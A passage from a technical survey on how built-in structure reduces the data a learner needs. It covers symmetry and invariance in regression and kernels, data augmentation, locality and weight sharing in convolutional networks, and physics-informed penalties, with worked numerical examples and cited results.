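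The number of transformations does not appear in the formula. Ten features have 3,628,800 permutations but only ten cyclic shifts, which move every feature along by the same number of places, wrapping from the end to the beginning. Invariance under either group forces all ten weights to be equal and saves 0.45. Invariance to flipping only the first feature's sign forces that feature's weight to zero and saves 0.05.

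The size of the group can matter more for equivariant functions than for invariant ones. Consider a linear map with ten inputs and ten outputs, where reordering the inputs should reorder the outputs in the same way. Without this constraint, the map has 100 weights. Requiring it for cyclic shifts leaves ten free weights (the map is then a convolution), while requiring it for all permutations leaves two, one for the matching input and one shared by the other nine. With 31 examples, the excess risk of unconstrained least squares, summed over the outputs, is 5.0. Cyclic symmetry reduces this by 4.5 and permutation symmetry by 4.9.

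### When there are about as many examples as weights

The expected saving becomes infinite when n is between d − 1 and d + 1. With ten examples and ten weights, least squares can fit the noise exactly. But some combination of the features usually varies very little across the examples, so reproducing the noise takes very large weights on that combination. The table below gives the excess risk for ten features, noise of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1.

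| Examples | Least squares | Averaged after fitting | One shared weight from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 0.13 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 101 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

At 12 examples, averaging reduces excess risk by 9.0, but mostly because unpenalised least squares does so badly. Predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of only 1, and well-tuned weight decay does no worse than that. The table also shows a drawback of imposing the symmetry after fitting: averaging removes nine of the ten directions, but the remaining one keeps the instability of the original fit. A model with one shared weight doesn't estimate the other nine, so it avoids this instability at ten examples.

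The theorem therefore does not show whether symmetry still helps a learner that has a sensible penalty. Elesedy answers this for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, and penalises functions that vary sharply. If the labels are noisy and the kernel can express asymmetric functions, averaging strictly reduces the expected error however strong the penalty is. So the penalty shrinks the part of the learned function that averages to zero but does not remove it.

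### Group size and dimension in kernel regression

Linear functions can violate a symmetry in only a few ways, so they are a poor guide to how much a flexible learner might gain from invariance. A kernel method can fit much more varied functions, and averaging its kernel over the symmetry group builds in the invariance before training. The averaged kernel measures similarity between orbits instead of individual inputs.

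Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that the excess risk of such a learner, with the best penalty strength, is proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here s is the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The space of orbits, in which each orbit counts as one point, has dimension d and volume V.

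A finite group divides V by the number of transformations |G| and leaves d unchanged, so n examples are as useful as n × |G| examples without the invariance. The multiplier |G| is 4 for quarter turns, 1,024 for images of 32 × 32 pixels that may shift in both directions and wrap round at the edges, and 3,628,800 for sets of ten objects whose order is irrelevant. The excess risk falls by a smaller factor. For quarter turns with s = 8 and d = 12, the exponent is 8/14 = 0.571 and the factor is 4^0.571 = 2.2.

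A continuous group, such as all shifts in space, lowers the dimension d as well. Four atoms have twelve coordinates. If shifting all four together doesn't change the label, three of the coordinates are redundant and d falls from 12 to 9. With s = 8, the exponent rises from 0.571 to 8/12.5 = 0.64, and a learner needs 37 times as much data to cut the excess risk to a tenth, instead of 56 times. If rotating the atoms together doesn't change the label either, d falls to 6 and the learner needs 24 times as much. The advantage of a continuous symmetry therefore keeps growing as the sample grows, whereas a finite group has the same effect as multiplying the sample by a fixed number.

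Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all symmetric targets of the given smoothness, which limits what symmetry can save. The ordinary kernel's rate is the best possible across all smooth targets, including asymmetric ones, but the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary kernel has to do that badly when the target is symmetric.

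### Why the full saving may come late

At realistic sample sizes, the saving for sets of ten objects is much smaller than the multiplier of 3.6 million suggests. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) explain why in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. They consider inputs on a sphere, where any reasonable function is a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. With little data, a learner can estimate only the low-degree polynomials. The saving therefore depends on what share of those polynomials is symmetric, and that share approaches 1/|G| only as the degree grows.

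We can count the polynomials for ten features:

| Degree | Independent polynomials | Unchanged by cyclic shifts | Unchanged by all permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 210 | 21 | 2 |
| 4 | 660 | 67 | 3 |

For cyclic shifts the share is close to 1/10 from the start, so the full saving comes immediately. Permutations leave 7 of the 934 polynomials up to degree four, which saves a factor of about 133, a large saving but far below 3.6 million. Many permutations move only two or three features. Such a permutation barely changes most low-degree polynomials, so requiring invariance to it rules out little that the other permutations haven't already ruled out.

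Bietti and colleagues saw this delay in a small simulation with twelve features and up to 5,000 training examples. One target was unaffected by shifts within blocks of two features (2⁶ = 64 transformations), and the other by shifts within blocks of six (6² = 36). The invariant kernel's advantage appeared later for the blocks of two, even though that target has more transformations. They tuned the penalty on the test examples, which makes every kernel look slightly better than it is, but this is unlikely to explain the order in which the gains appeared.

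They also show that the symmetric and ordinary kernels have the same approximation error on a symmetric target, so the whole gain comes from lower variance.

Even the full saving may not make a hard problem easy. If the target is continuous but has sharp corners, and there are twelve features, the excess risk falls as n^(−2/13). Knowing that the target is invariant to a group of 64 transformations then helps as much as having 64 times as much data, but this lowers the excess risk by a factor of only 1.9.

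### Built-in symmetry and data augmentation

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, with the same labels, instead of changing the model. In linear regression, this can give exactly the same result as building the symmetry into the model. Suppose training averages the squared error over all permutations of every example. This loss is convex and treats all orderings of the weights alike, so replacing each weight with the mean of the weights never increases it. The best weights are therefore equal, and the fit is the same as with one shared weight, with an excess risk of 0.034 at 31 examples.

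This argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the weights. A single network trained on augmented data is generally only approximately symmetric. But an infinite ensemble of networks, all trained on fully augmented data, is equivariant in expectation, a result that *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) includes as a special case. Roughly, neither the random starting weights nor the augmented data is biased toward any orientation, so the networks' departures from symmetry cancel out.

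A network with built-in symmetry is symmetric on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set. A network trained with data augmentation has to learn the symmetry from transformed examples and may not extend it to unfamiliar inputs. The learned symmetry doesn't have to be exact, though. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) proves that, near a symmetric setting of the weights, the error from asymmetry grows with the square of the distance from that setting, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

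Experiments give conflicting results on whether large networks trained with data augmentation can match networks with built-in symmetry, partly because a fair comparison is difficult. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), augmented networks never reached the accuracy of symmetric ones, but the symmetric networks in effect averaged over each input's whole orbit at test time, while the augmented networks processed each input once.

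Full augmentation also takes a lot of computation when the group is large. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, show that a random sample of transformations, drawn once before training, can replace the full group. To bring the gradient of the fully augmented loss below ε, the sample needs about log|G|/ε² transformations, while drawing new ones at every step takes about 1/ε⁴. For all permutations of ten features and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,500 against 10,000, ignoring constants.

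Training on the fixed sample needs fewer distinct transformations but more computation. It takes about 100 steps and uses all 1,500 transformations at each step, so it computes about 150,000 gradients per training example, compared with 10,000 for the other method. It therefore makes sense if valid transformations are hard to find. The theorem applies to finite groups and sufficiently smooth losses, and a small gradient on the augmented loss does not guarantee anything about test error.

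Building in a symmetry and augmenting fully both discard orientation, which is a drawback when orientation is informative, for instance when damaged parts on a conveyor belt tend to land on one side. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that if some orientations are more common in the data, gradient descent on an equivariant network still learns the same solution as it would from a fully augmented version of those data.

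In practice people often augment with transformations that are not exact symmetries, such as slight rotations of handwritten digits. A small rotation of a 6 is still a 6, but half a turn makes it a 9. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, analyse this case by building on an older bound:

gap between test and training error ≤ √(2R²I/n)

I is how much information the trained weights contain about the training set, and R measures the spread of the loss (R = 1/2 if the loss lies between 0 and 1). With 50,000 examples and I = 1,000 natural units (about 1,440 bits), the expected gap is at most 0.1. This limit on overfitting falls as the weights retain less information about the training examples.

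The three parts of their bound with augmentation measure how far the augmented data differ from the original data, how much the weights depend on the training examples, and how sensitive the result is to the choice of transformations. They relate all three to the group diameter, the furthest that any transformation moves an input. Larger transformations regularise more strongly, making the weights depend less on individual examples, but they also make the data less realistic and increase bias and sensitivity. In experiments with small rotations and shifts on images of digits and clothing, augmentation reduced the information that the weights held about the training data.

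However, the diameter is a rather crude guide. Rotating a cell image by 180° moves it far in pixel space, but if all orientations are equally common, augmentation leaves the data distribution unchanged and this part of the penalty is zero. The diameter is more useful when nobody knows which transformations are true symmetries.

### Approximate symmetry

A built-in symmetry that is slightly false helps only while data are scarce, just like the equal-weights constraint when the true weights are slightly unequal. So there should be a best amount of symmetry for a given sample size, and *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) treats the choice as minimising expected error at that size.

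Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, derive such a trade-off for a broad class of models. They let a model respect only a share λ of the transformations, and only up to an error ε. The transformations it respects need not form a group, which is useful for digits, since rotations of up to 30° do not form one (two of them can add up to 60°). For a finite set of rotations in a plane and ε = 0, the part of their bound that depends on λ is

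C²λ² + C₁/√(nλ)

where C and C₁ are constants. The left-hand term limits the error from imposing symmetry that the target may lack, and the right-hand term limits overfitting. If both constants are 1, the bound is lowest at λ = 0.23 with 100 examples and at λ = 0.09 with 10,000, so the best share of symmetry falls as the data grow.

Petrache and Trivedi take this to confirm that a model's symmetry should match that of the data. The final bound supports this less strongly than it appears to, because C depends on how quickly the target can vary and does not go to zero for an exactly symmetric target. Minimising the bound would therefore lead to choosing less than full symmetry even where full symmetry is correct. An earlier step in their proof gives better support, because the approximation error there depends on how far the target departs from symmetry and is zero for an exactly symmetric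 target. They say they don't expect the final bound to be sharp at this level of generality, and it doesn't cover some important groups, including all permutations of a long list.

A target can also be nearly unchanged by a large number of small distortions. Bietti and colleagues consider slight local rearrangements of a row of d pixels. There are at least 1.714^d of these, compared with d cyclic shifts, and the eventual saving in data for a kernel built around them also grows exponentially with d. Photographs may be closer to this case, although these rearrangements shuffle pixels rather than smoothly bending the image.

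Approximate symmetry can also be much cheaper to compute. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, ask how many transformed copies of an input a model has to average over. For a rich enough class of functions, exact invariance requires all |G| of them. Removing all but a fraction ε of the squared asymmetry takes at most about (8/3) × log|G|/ε. For the permutations of ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 400 instead of 3,628,800. For a group of 100 rotations it comes to 123, which is more than the whole group, so the guarantee is only useful for large groups. (For any one function, m random transformations leave 1/m of the squared asymmetry on average, whatever the size of the group. The logarithm comes from requiring the same transformations to work for every function in the class.)

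The theorem holds only if the class of functions is rich enough. For linear functions of ten features, averaging over the ten cyclic shifts already gives exact permutation invariance. The theorem guarantees that all 3,628,800 permutations are necessary once the class includes polynomials of degree 54. It also applies only to averages with fixed weights, so it doesn't cover methods such as sorting the features by size before passing them to a model, which gives exact permutation invariance with very little computation. The theorem concerns the number of transformations and does not show that approximate symmetry needs fewer training examples.

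### Trained networks

Elesedy and Zaidi's exact formula applies to linear models, and the sample multipliers from Tahmasebi and Jegelka and from Bietti and colleagues apply to kernel methods. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods under some training conditions, so the kernel results may carry over to them. But networks in ordinary use can learn their own features, which a fixed kernel can't do.

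The averaging result applies to any trained network, but it compares the network with its own average, not with a separate network trained with the symmetry built in.

Most theorems about networks with built-in symmetry give upper bounds on the gap between training and test error. *Generalization Bounds for Equivariant Networks on Markov Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves one for multi-layer networks, including when successive training examples depend on each other. Equivariance forces many entries of each weight matrix to be zero or tied together, so the network can represent fewer functions and the bound is lower. The paper also cites an earlier result in which the bound for a finite symmetry group G is up to √|G| times smaller, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. There are four rotations by quarter turns, so the bound for them can be as low as half.

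Elesedy and Zaidi object that a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. Gradient descent might already favour nearly symmetric solutions in an unconstrained network, and building in the symmetry would then gain little even though the bound improved. Equivariance also reduces what a network of a given size can express, as *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves. A symmetric network may therefore need to be larger to represent the same target. The paper attributes the benefit of equivariance to the lower complexity of the functions that remain.

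None of these theorems shows that a trained network with built-in symmetry needs |G| times fewer examples than an ordinary network trained with or without data augmentation. Evidence has to come from experiments, for example with image classifiers that reuse each filter in several orientations.

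## Locality and weight sharing in convolutional networks

A convolutional network builds in two assumptions about images. The first, weight sharing, is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which is a shift symmetry. The second, locality, is that useful patterns consist of neighbouring pixels. Locality is not a symmetry, so the theory of invariance doesn't cover it. Researchers measure how much each assumption helps by comparing convolutional networks with networks that have only locality, or neither.

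### Three networks on the same image

A greyscale image of 12 × 12 pixels can be divided into 16 patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Each of three networks has 16 hidden units and adds up their outputs to get a score.

In the fully connected network, each of the 16 units has its own weight for each of the 144 pixels, for a total of 2,304 weights. In the locally connected network, each unit is connected only to its own nine-pixel patch, so there are 16 × 9 = 144 weights. The convolutional network has the same connections, but all 16 units share nine weights. Practical networks have overlapping patches and many filters, but the three types differ in the same way.

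Setting the weights outside each patch to zero turns the fully connected network into a locally connected one, and using the same filters at every patch turns that into a convolutional one. Each network can therefore represent everything that the next one can.

This nesting makes it hard to prove that fully connected networks need more data. A training algorithm could set 2,160 of the 2,304 weights to zero, keep the rest equal across patches, and learn exactly what a convolutional network would learn from the same examples. Any proof therefore has to assume something about the training algorithm.

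Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with two, four or six layers and various widths. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate on test images whatever the number of weights, so the number of weights alone doesn't explain their advantage.

### The rotation argument

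Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, base their proof on the fact that rotating the data makes no difference to ordinary training. "Rotation" here means mixing the pixel values, not turning the picture. With two pixels, a rotation by 45° replaces x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. With 144 pixels, a typical rotation turns a photograph into something like static but preserves the distances between images. Rearrangements of the pixels and reflections, such as flipping the sign of one pixel, also count as rotations.

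The argument compares two fully connected networks that start with the same weights in every layer after the first. One starts with first-layer weight matrix A and trains on images x. The other starts with AUᵀ, where U is a rotation, and trains on the rotated images Ux.

1. The hidden units of the second network receive AUᵀUx. A rotation satisfies UᵀU = I, so this equals Ax, which is what the first network's units receive. Both networks therefore give the same outputs and make the same errors.
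2. The gradient for the first layer is the error signal at the hidden units multiplied by the input. It is exᵀ in the first network and exᵀUᵀ in the second. After one step of gradient descent, the second network's weights are still the first network's weights times Uᵀ, and the same holds after every later step.
3. If the entries of A are independent draws from one normal distribution, AUᵀ has the same distribution as A. The second network is then simply an ordinary network trained on rotated images.

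So gradient descent on a fully connected network learns a task and every rotated version of it equally well. It does as well on photographs that a rotation has turned into static as on the originals, and it needs enough examples to distinguish the versions. The argument doesn't apply to a convolutional network, because if you rotate its weight matrix, the result is generally not a convolution.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple task. Each image has a single non-zero pixel, with value +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. Suppose there are 100 pixels and 50 random training examples. About 60% of the pixels will never have been non-zero in training. Flipping the sign of such a pixel leaves every training image unchanged but reverses the label of a test image in which that pixel is non-zero. The trained network must therefore be equally likely to answer "+1" for both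 versions of the test image, so it is wrong half the time on those pixels and its overall error is at least 30%. Getting the error down to 5% takes at least about 230 examples, whereas a network with one weight shared across all pixels needs one.

Their main theorem gives a much larger gap. The pixel values are independent and normally distributed, and the label depends on which half of the image has the larger sum of squares. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of these images, so the learner can't use the images alone to work out which rotated version of the task it has been given. That information has to come from the labels, and each label carries at most one bit.

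The learner has to tell apart many rotated versions of the same rule. With two pixels, the original rule is "x₁² is larger than x₂²", and a 45° rotation turns it into "x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs". With 2d pixels, Li and colleagues identify a family of rotated rules with d(d − 1)/2 adjustable angles, or 2,556 for a 144-pixel image. The learner needs a fixed number of bits to determine each angle, so the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of pixels. Their convolutional network squares each pixel through a filter one pixel wide and adds up each half of the image. It has four adjustable numbers whatever the image size, so the number of examples it needs does not depend on that size.

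The theorem doesn't specify the constants, but a version for numerical labels does. In this version, each label is a weighted sum of the squared pixel values, with unknown weights. For 100 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 4,634 examples to reduce the squared error to 10% of the labels' mean square, while a convolutional network needs at most 100. A general quadratic function of 100 pixels has 5,050 coefficients, one for each square and each product of two pixels, but the convolutional network includes only the 100 squares. Each pixel still has its own output weight, so the saving comes from locality, not weight sharing.

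These tasks don't look much like vision. In the sum-of-squares task, shifting the image by half its width reverses the label, so the task isn't shift-invariant. Li and colleagues also tried a similar rule on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the label was whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks again did better, but this label is still artificial.

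### Why weight decay cannot replace the structure

At every step, weight decay subtracts a small multiple of A from the first network's weights and the same multiple of AUᵀ from the second's, so the second network's weights remain the first network's weights times Uᵀ. Rotation also leaves the penalty unchanged. For example, rotating the weights (2, 1) by 45° gives (0.71, 2.12), and the squares add up to 5 in both cases. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on which directions correspond to individual pixels or which pixels are neighbours. This is why weight decay did equally well in the ten-weight example whatever the direction of the true weights.

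Tuning doesn't help either, because the sum-of-squares task is hard for every algorithm that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, whatever its weight decay, learning-rate schedule, momentum, depth or width. Andrew Ng used the rotation idea in 2004, but his method fixes the algorithm first and then finds a task that is hard for it, so a different amount of weight decay might have solved that task.

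Kernel methods have the same limitation if they measure similarity only by the distance between images, as the Gaussian kernel does. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that random convolutional filters helped a Gaussian kernel far more than a penalty on the squared weights did.

Two common training choices do depend on the pixel axes. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The sum is 3 for (2, 1) and 2.83 for the rotated weights, so the penalty is lower for some orientations than for others, especially those where many weights are zero. The optimiser Adam scales each weight's step using that weight's own past gradients, which also depends on the axes. The theorem about the sum-of-squares task therefore doesn't cover L1 penalties or Adam.

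But both still treat all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels makes no difference to them. Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for such algorithms. In a row of pixels, exactly two are lit, and the label records whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Suppose no training image has pixel 8 or 9 lit. Swapping those two pixels changes nothing in the training data, but it turns the adjacent pair 7 and 8 into the separated pair 7 and 9. The learner therefore can't tell these two test images apart. With 1,000 pixels, it needs at least 100 examples to reach 25% error. A convolutional network needs about nine to classify every image correctly with 99% probability.

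### A pattern hidden in one of 16 patches

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that earlier theorems of this kind used tasks that lacked the main feature of vision, a local pattern that can appear in different places. In their task, an image has k patches of d pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed unknown pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Independent noise covers the whole image.

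The analysis covers the three networks described above, with an extra threshold that keeps weak signals from activating the hidden units. For the 12 × 12 image, k = 16 and d = 9.

| Network | Weights | Examples needed | For k = 16, d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d = 2,304 | at least k²d | at least 2,304 |
| Locally connected | kd = 144 | between kd and k(k + d) | 144 to 400 |
| Convolutional | d = 9 | at most k + d | at most 25 |

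These are orders of magnitude only. The true bounds also contain the noise variance and unknown constants, and the upper limits contain logarithmic factors.

The locally connected network has to solve 16 separate problems, one for each patch. Each patch's filter has nine unknown weights and learns only from the images where the pattern fell in that patch, about one in 16, which gives 16 × 9 = 144. The fully connected network also has to learn where each patch is, so each of its 16 problems involves all 144 pixels, which gives 16 × 144 = 2,304. The convolutional network has the patch locations built in and learns a single filter from all the images.

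Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds guarantee that locality saves a factor of at least kd/(k + d), and that sharing then saves at least the same factor again. In the example, each factor is 5.8, which gives 33 in total, while comparing the first and last rows directly gives 92. The true saving from sharing may be closer to 16, the number of positions. One might expect only d where the bounds have k + d. Lahoti and colleagues think the extra k comes from how they analyse gradient descent, although it could also be necessary for efficient training.

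The lower bounds hold for any training method that is unaffected by the relevant rotations. For the locally connected network, these are rotations within each patch and permutations of whole patches. Weight decay is unaffected by all of them, so it supplies neither the missing weight sharing nor the missing locality.

Locality still helps when the pattern always appears in the same place, although weight sharing no longer does. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study inputs of n yes/no values whose label depends only on a short run of consecutive values at a fixed, unknown position. They prove that gradient descent learns such rules efficiently in a convolutional network, and that a locally connected network does just as well. In a fully connected network of reasonable size, gradient descent can fail to get started. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number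 of seven particular consecutive inputs are "yes". With 1,000 hidden units, the first layer's gradient at the start has an expected squared length of at most 0.000007, so gradient descent has almost no signal to use. This is a failure to train rather than overfitting, so locality also has a benefit unrelated to the amount of data.

### How much faster a shared filter learns

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) gives an exact result for weight sharing, rather than bounds, on a different task. A "teacher" network generates the labels by applying one filter at each of P positions, passing each result through an S-shaped function and adding up the outputs. Two student networks, one convolutional and one locally connected, are trained to reproduce the labels, with each example used only once. The theory is exact in the limit of very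 large D, where D is the number of features at each position.

When the positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected student goes through the same sequence of errors as the convolutional one but needs P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions. With 16 positions, it needs 16,000 examples to reach the error that the convolutional student reaches after 1,000. This is because each example gives the shared filter a gradient from all 16 positions, but gives each separate filter a gradient only from its own. Simulations with four positions and 1,000 features agreed closely with the theory.

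They also measured how many more examples a convolutional student needs when its filter is wider than necessary. If the filter is as wide as the teacher's, the number is proportional to D. If it is wider, they found by solving their equations numerically that the number is proportional to D log D. A filter three positions wide has three places to put a pattern one position wide, and training stalls for a while because the left and right placements are equally good. The random starting weights are slightly closer to one of them, by an amount proportional to 1/√D, and this difference has to grow exponentially before the filter settles on that placement. The increase in examples is mild, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the logarithm.

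Positions in photographs are normally correlated, which affects how the errors caused by noisy labels combine. At a fixed learning rate, noisy labels keep changing the weights, so the error levels off above zero, at a floor proportional to the learning rate and the noise variance. Each filter in the locally connected student has its own random error, and these errors partly cancel in the sum. The convolutional student uses the same filter at every position, so when the positions resemble each other, the resulting errors are also similar and add up.

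Mori and Weber's formulas give the convolutional student a floor 3.2 times that of the locally connected one when there are six positions, the correlation between every pair is 0.5, and the teacher weights have variance 1. So a constraint that is exactly true of the task can still make predictions worse. In the least-squares example a true constraint could only help, but that learner solved for the best weights directly and had no learning rate to set.

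The disadvantage mostly reflects the choice of learning rate. When positions are correlated, the convolutional student does best with a lower rate, which also lowers the floor. When Mori and Weber tuned the rate separately for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better in short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional student did better in long runs. Anyone comparing the two architectures at a single learning rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

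Because each example appears only once, the analysis doesn't cover overfitting from repeated passes over a small training set. The main results also assume that all pairs of positions are equally correlated, whereas in photographs correlation falls with distance.

### Learning locality with a different penalty

If an L1 penalty depends on the pixel axes, it may recover some of the structure that weight decay can't. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested this with three matched networks. The first is convolutional, with a single layer of 9 × 9 filters (roughly 36,000 weights) followed by two fully connected layers. The second removes the weight sharing, which increases the first layer to roughly 9 million weights. The third also connects every first-layer unit to every pixel, which increases it to roughly 118 million. The remaining layers are identical and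 have about 138 million weights in each network.

The table shows test accuracy after 4,000 passes through the training data. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.05% | 62.51% | 93.38% |
| Locally connected | 85.86% | 62.03% | 93.98% |
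| Fully connected, weight decay tuned | 78.63% | 51.43% | 91.80% |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty | 82.45% | 55.58% | 93.80% |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO | 85.19% | 59.56% | 94.07% |

In the first three rows, locality matters far more than sharing. On CIFAR-10, locality accounts for 7.2 points of the 8.4-point gap between the fully connected and convolutional networks, and on SVHN, sharing makes the result 0.6 points worse. But the experiment probably understates the value of sharing. The training data included randomly cropped copies of the images, so the unshared filters were trained on the same content in several positions. The convolutional network also had fully connected layers on top, so it was not shift-invariant as a whole.

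β-LASSO takes its name from the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. At each step it moves the weights along the gradient, including the gradient of an L1 penalty of strength λ, and then sets every weight smaller than βλ to zero. With β = 50 and λ = 0.00001, that removes all weights below 0.0005. Until then, the best result for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had been 78.62%, which took heavy augmentation and a separate pretraining stage. Neyshabur matched that with tuned weight decay and long training alone, and β-LASSO added another 6.6 points, almost reaching the locally connected network.

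The filters became local during training. Each first-layer unit kept weights mainly in one small region of the image, and the layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network. Within a region, the units used scattered pixels rather than all of them, presumably because adjacent pixels carry much the same information.

The penalty contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the network must have learned this from the data. Neyshabur points out that shuffling the pixels would not change the result. This is true only if the augmentation comes before the shuffling, because cropping an image or rotating it slightly depends on how its pixels are arranged. The augmented training data therefore still supplied some knowledge of images. The method was also computationally demanding, because it used over three thousand times as many first-layer weights as the convolutional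 network and setting weights to zero saved no computation.

Neyshabur gave a theoretical reason for not trying to recover weight sharing. In a bound based on description length, like the one Wilson uses, making weights equal saves bits only if there is a short description of which weights are equal, such as "the same filter at every position". An arbitrary pattern of equal weights can take as many bits to list as it saves, so a penalty that only pulls weights together shouldn't be expected to help.

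Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Weight-Sharing Regularization*, tried it anyway. Their penalty is proportional to the sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs of weights, and their optimiser makes many weights exactly equal. On CIFAR-10, after 400 passes, it raised a fully connected network from 69.20% to 73.50%. Their version of the L1 penalty reached 73.66%, the two together 73.75%, and the matching convolutional network 81.85%. Without error bars, the first three of those results are impossible to rank. The sharing penalty clearly helped, but it added almost nothing to sparsity, which is roughly what the description-length argument would suggest. (β-LASSO reached only 71.37% in this comparison, which had a tenth of the training time.)

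Weight sharing mattered more in their other experiment. They shifted handwritten digits by random amounts, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge, and trained on 60% of the usual data. The fully connected network correctly classified 99.89% of its training examples but only 92.40% of the test examples. An L1 penalty raised the test accuracy to 93.57% and the sharing penalty raised it to 95.04%, while a shift-invariant convolutional network reached 98.82%.

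They then shuffled the pixels either before or after the random shift. Shuffling before the shift destroys locality but keeps the shift symmetry, and the convolutional network still reached 97.98% accuracy. Shuffling after the shift destroys both, and its accuracy fell to 71.32%. Neither shuffle affected the fully connected networks. So on this task nearly all of the benefit came from weight sharing, the opposite of what Neyshabur found on photographs. The difference makes sense because here a digit could appear anywhere and the convolutional network was invariant to shifts from input to output.

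### Local filters without a penalty

Later work found that fully connected networks can develop local filters even without a sparsity penalty, and that this depends on structure in the images beyond their average and the correlations between pairs of pixels. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a procedure that trains a network, deletes the 30% of remaining weights closest to zero, resets the rest to values from early in training and repeats. After ten rounds, 97.2% of the weights are gone, and in networks trained on small photographs the surviving connections form local patches, as Pellegrini and Biroli had reported in 2022. When Redman and colleagues replaced the photographs with normally distributed artificial images that had the same average and pairwise correlations, the local patches did not appear.

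The artificial images look blurred because sharp edges depend on relationships among more than two pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, had already found the same dependence using gradient descent without pruning. They trained a network to distinguish finely textured images from coarsely textured ones. When the images had sharp edges, about half of the hidden units developed local filters, which together covered the whole image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. When the images were normally distributed with the same correlations between pixels, the units learned wave-like filters that spanned the whole image.

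Learning the structure this way takes far more data than building it in. In one of the experiments where the filters came to cover the image, Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 training examples per pixel, or 40 million for images of 20 × 20 pixels.

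## Physical equations as constraints

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. For example, a weight on a spring accelerates in proportion to its displacement and in the opposite direction. Physics-informed learning fits a function to measurements and adds a penalty for departing from such an equation. This is a soft constraint, like the momentum penalty for the two carts. Hamiltonian networks, which conserve a learned energy, instead build physics into the architecture. How much the penalty reduces the data needed depends on how many functions satisfy the equation and how accurate the equation is.

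### A spring with 33 coefficients

Let y(t) be the position of the weight at time t, and choose the unit of time so that the equation is y″ + 9y = 0, where y″ is the acceleration. Every solution has the form a cos 3t + b sin 3t, so the only unknowns are the two numbers a and b, which depend on the starting position and velocity.

Suppose we fit 100 noisy measurements, evenly spaced over three swings, with a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each frequency from 1 to 16. We scale each wave to a mean square of 1. The model has 33 coefficients, so if the noise has variance 1, least squares has an excess risk of 33/100 = 0.33.

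We can penalise departures from y″ + 9y = 0 by adding λ times the average of (y″ + 9y)² to the sum of squared errors. Differentiating a wave of frequency j twice multiplies it by −j², so the penalty weights its squared coefficient by (9 − j²)². This weight is 25 at frequency 2, zero at frequency 3, 49 at frequency 4 and 61,009 at frequency 16. The effective dimension falls from 33 to 7.8 with λ = 1 and to 2.2 with λ = 100. As λ tends to infinity, the effective dimension approaches 2 and the excess risk approaches 0.02.

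Koshizuka and Sato (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions*. As they added waves, the test error of ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) rose, while the error with the equation as a constraint stayed stable. When they left the correct frequency out of the list, the test error with ten measurements and 17 functions was 1.435. Of this, 1.430 came from the model's inability to represent the solution, which correct physics cannot fix.

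### The three-term objective

For functions of several variables, such as position and time, we usually can't list a few waves in advance. Physics-informed kernel regression instead minimises

average squared error on the data + λ‖f‖² + μ‖D(f) − g‖²

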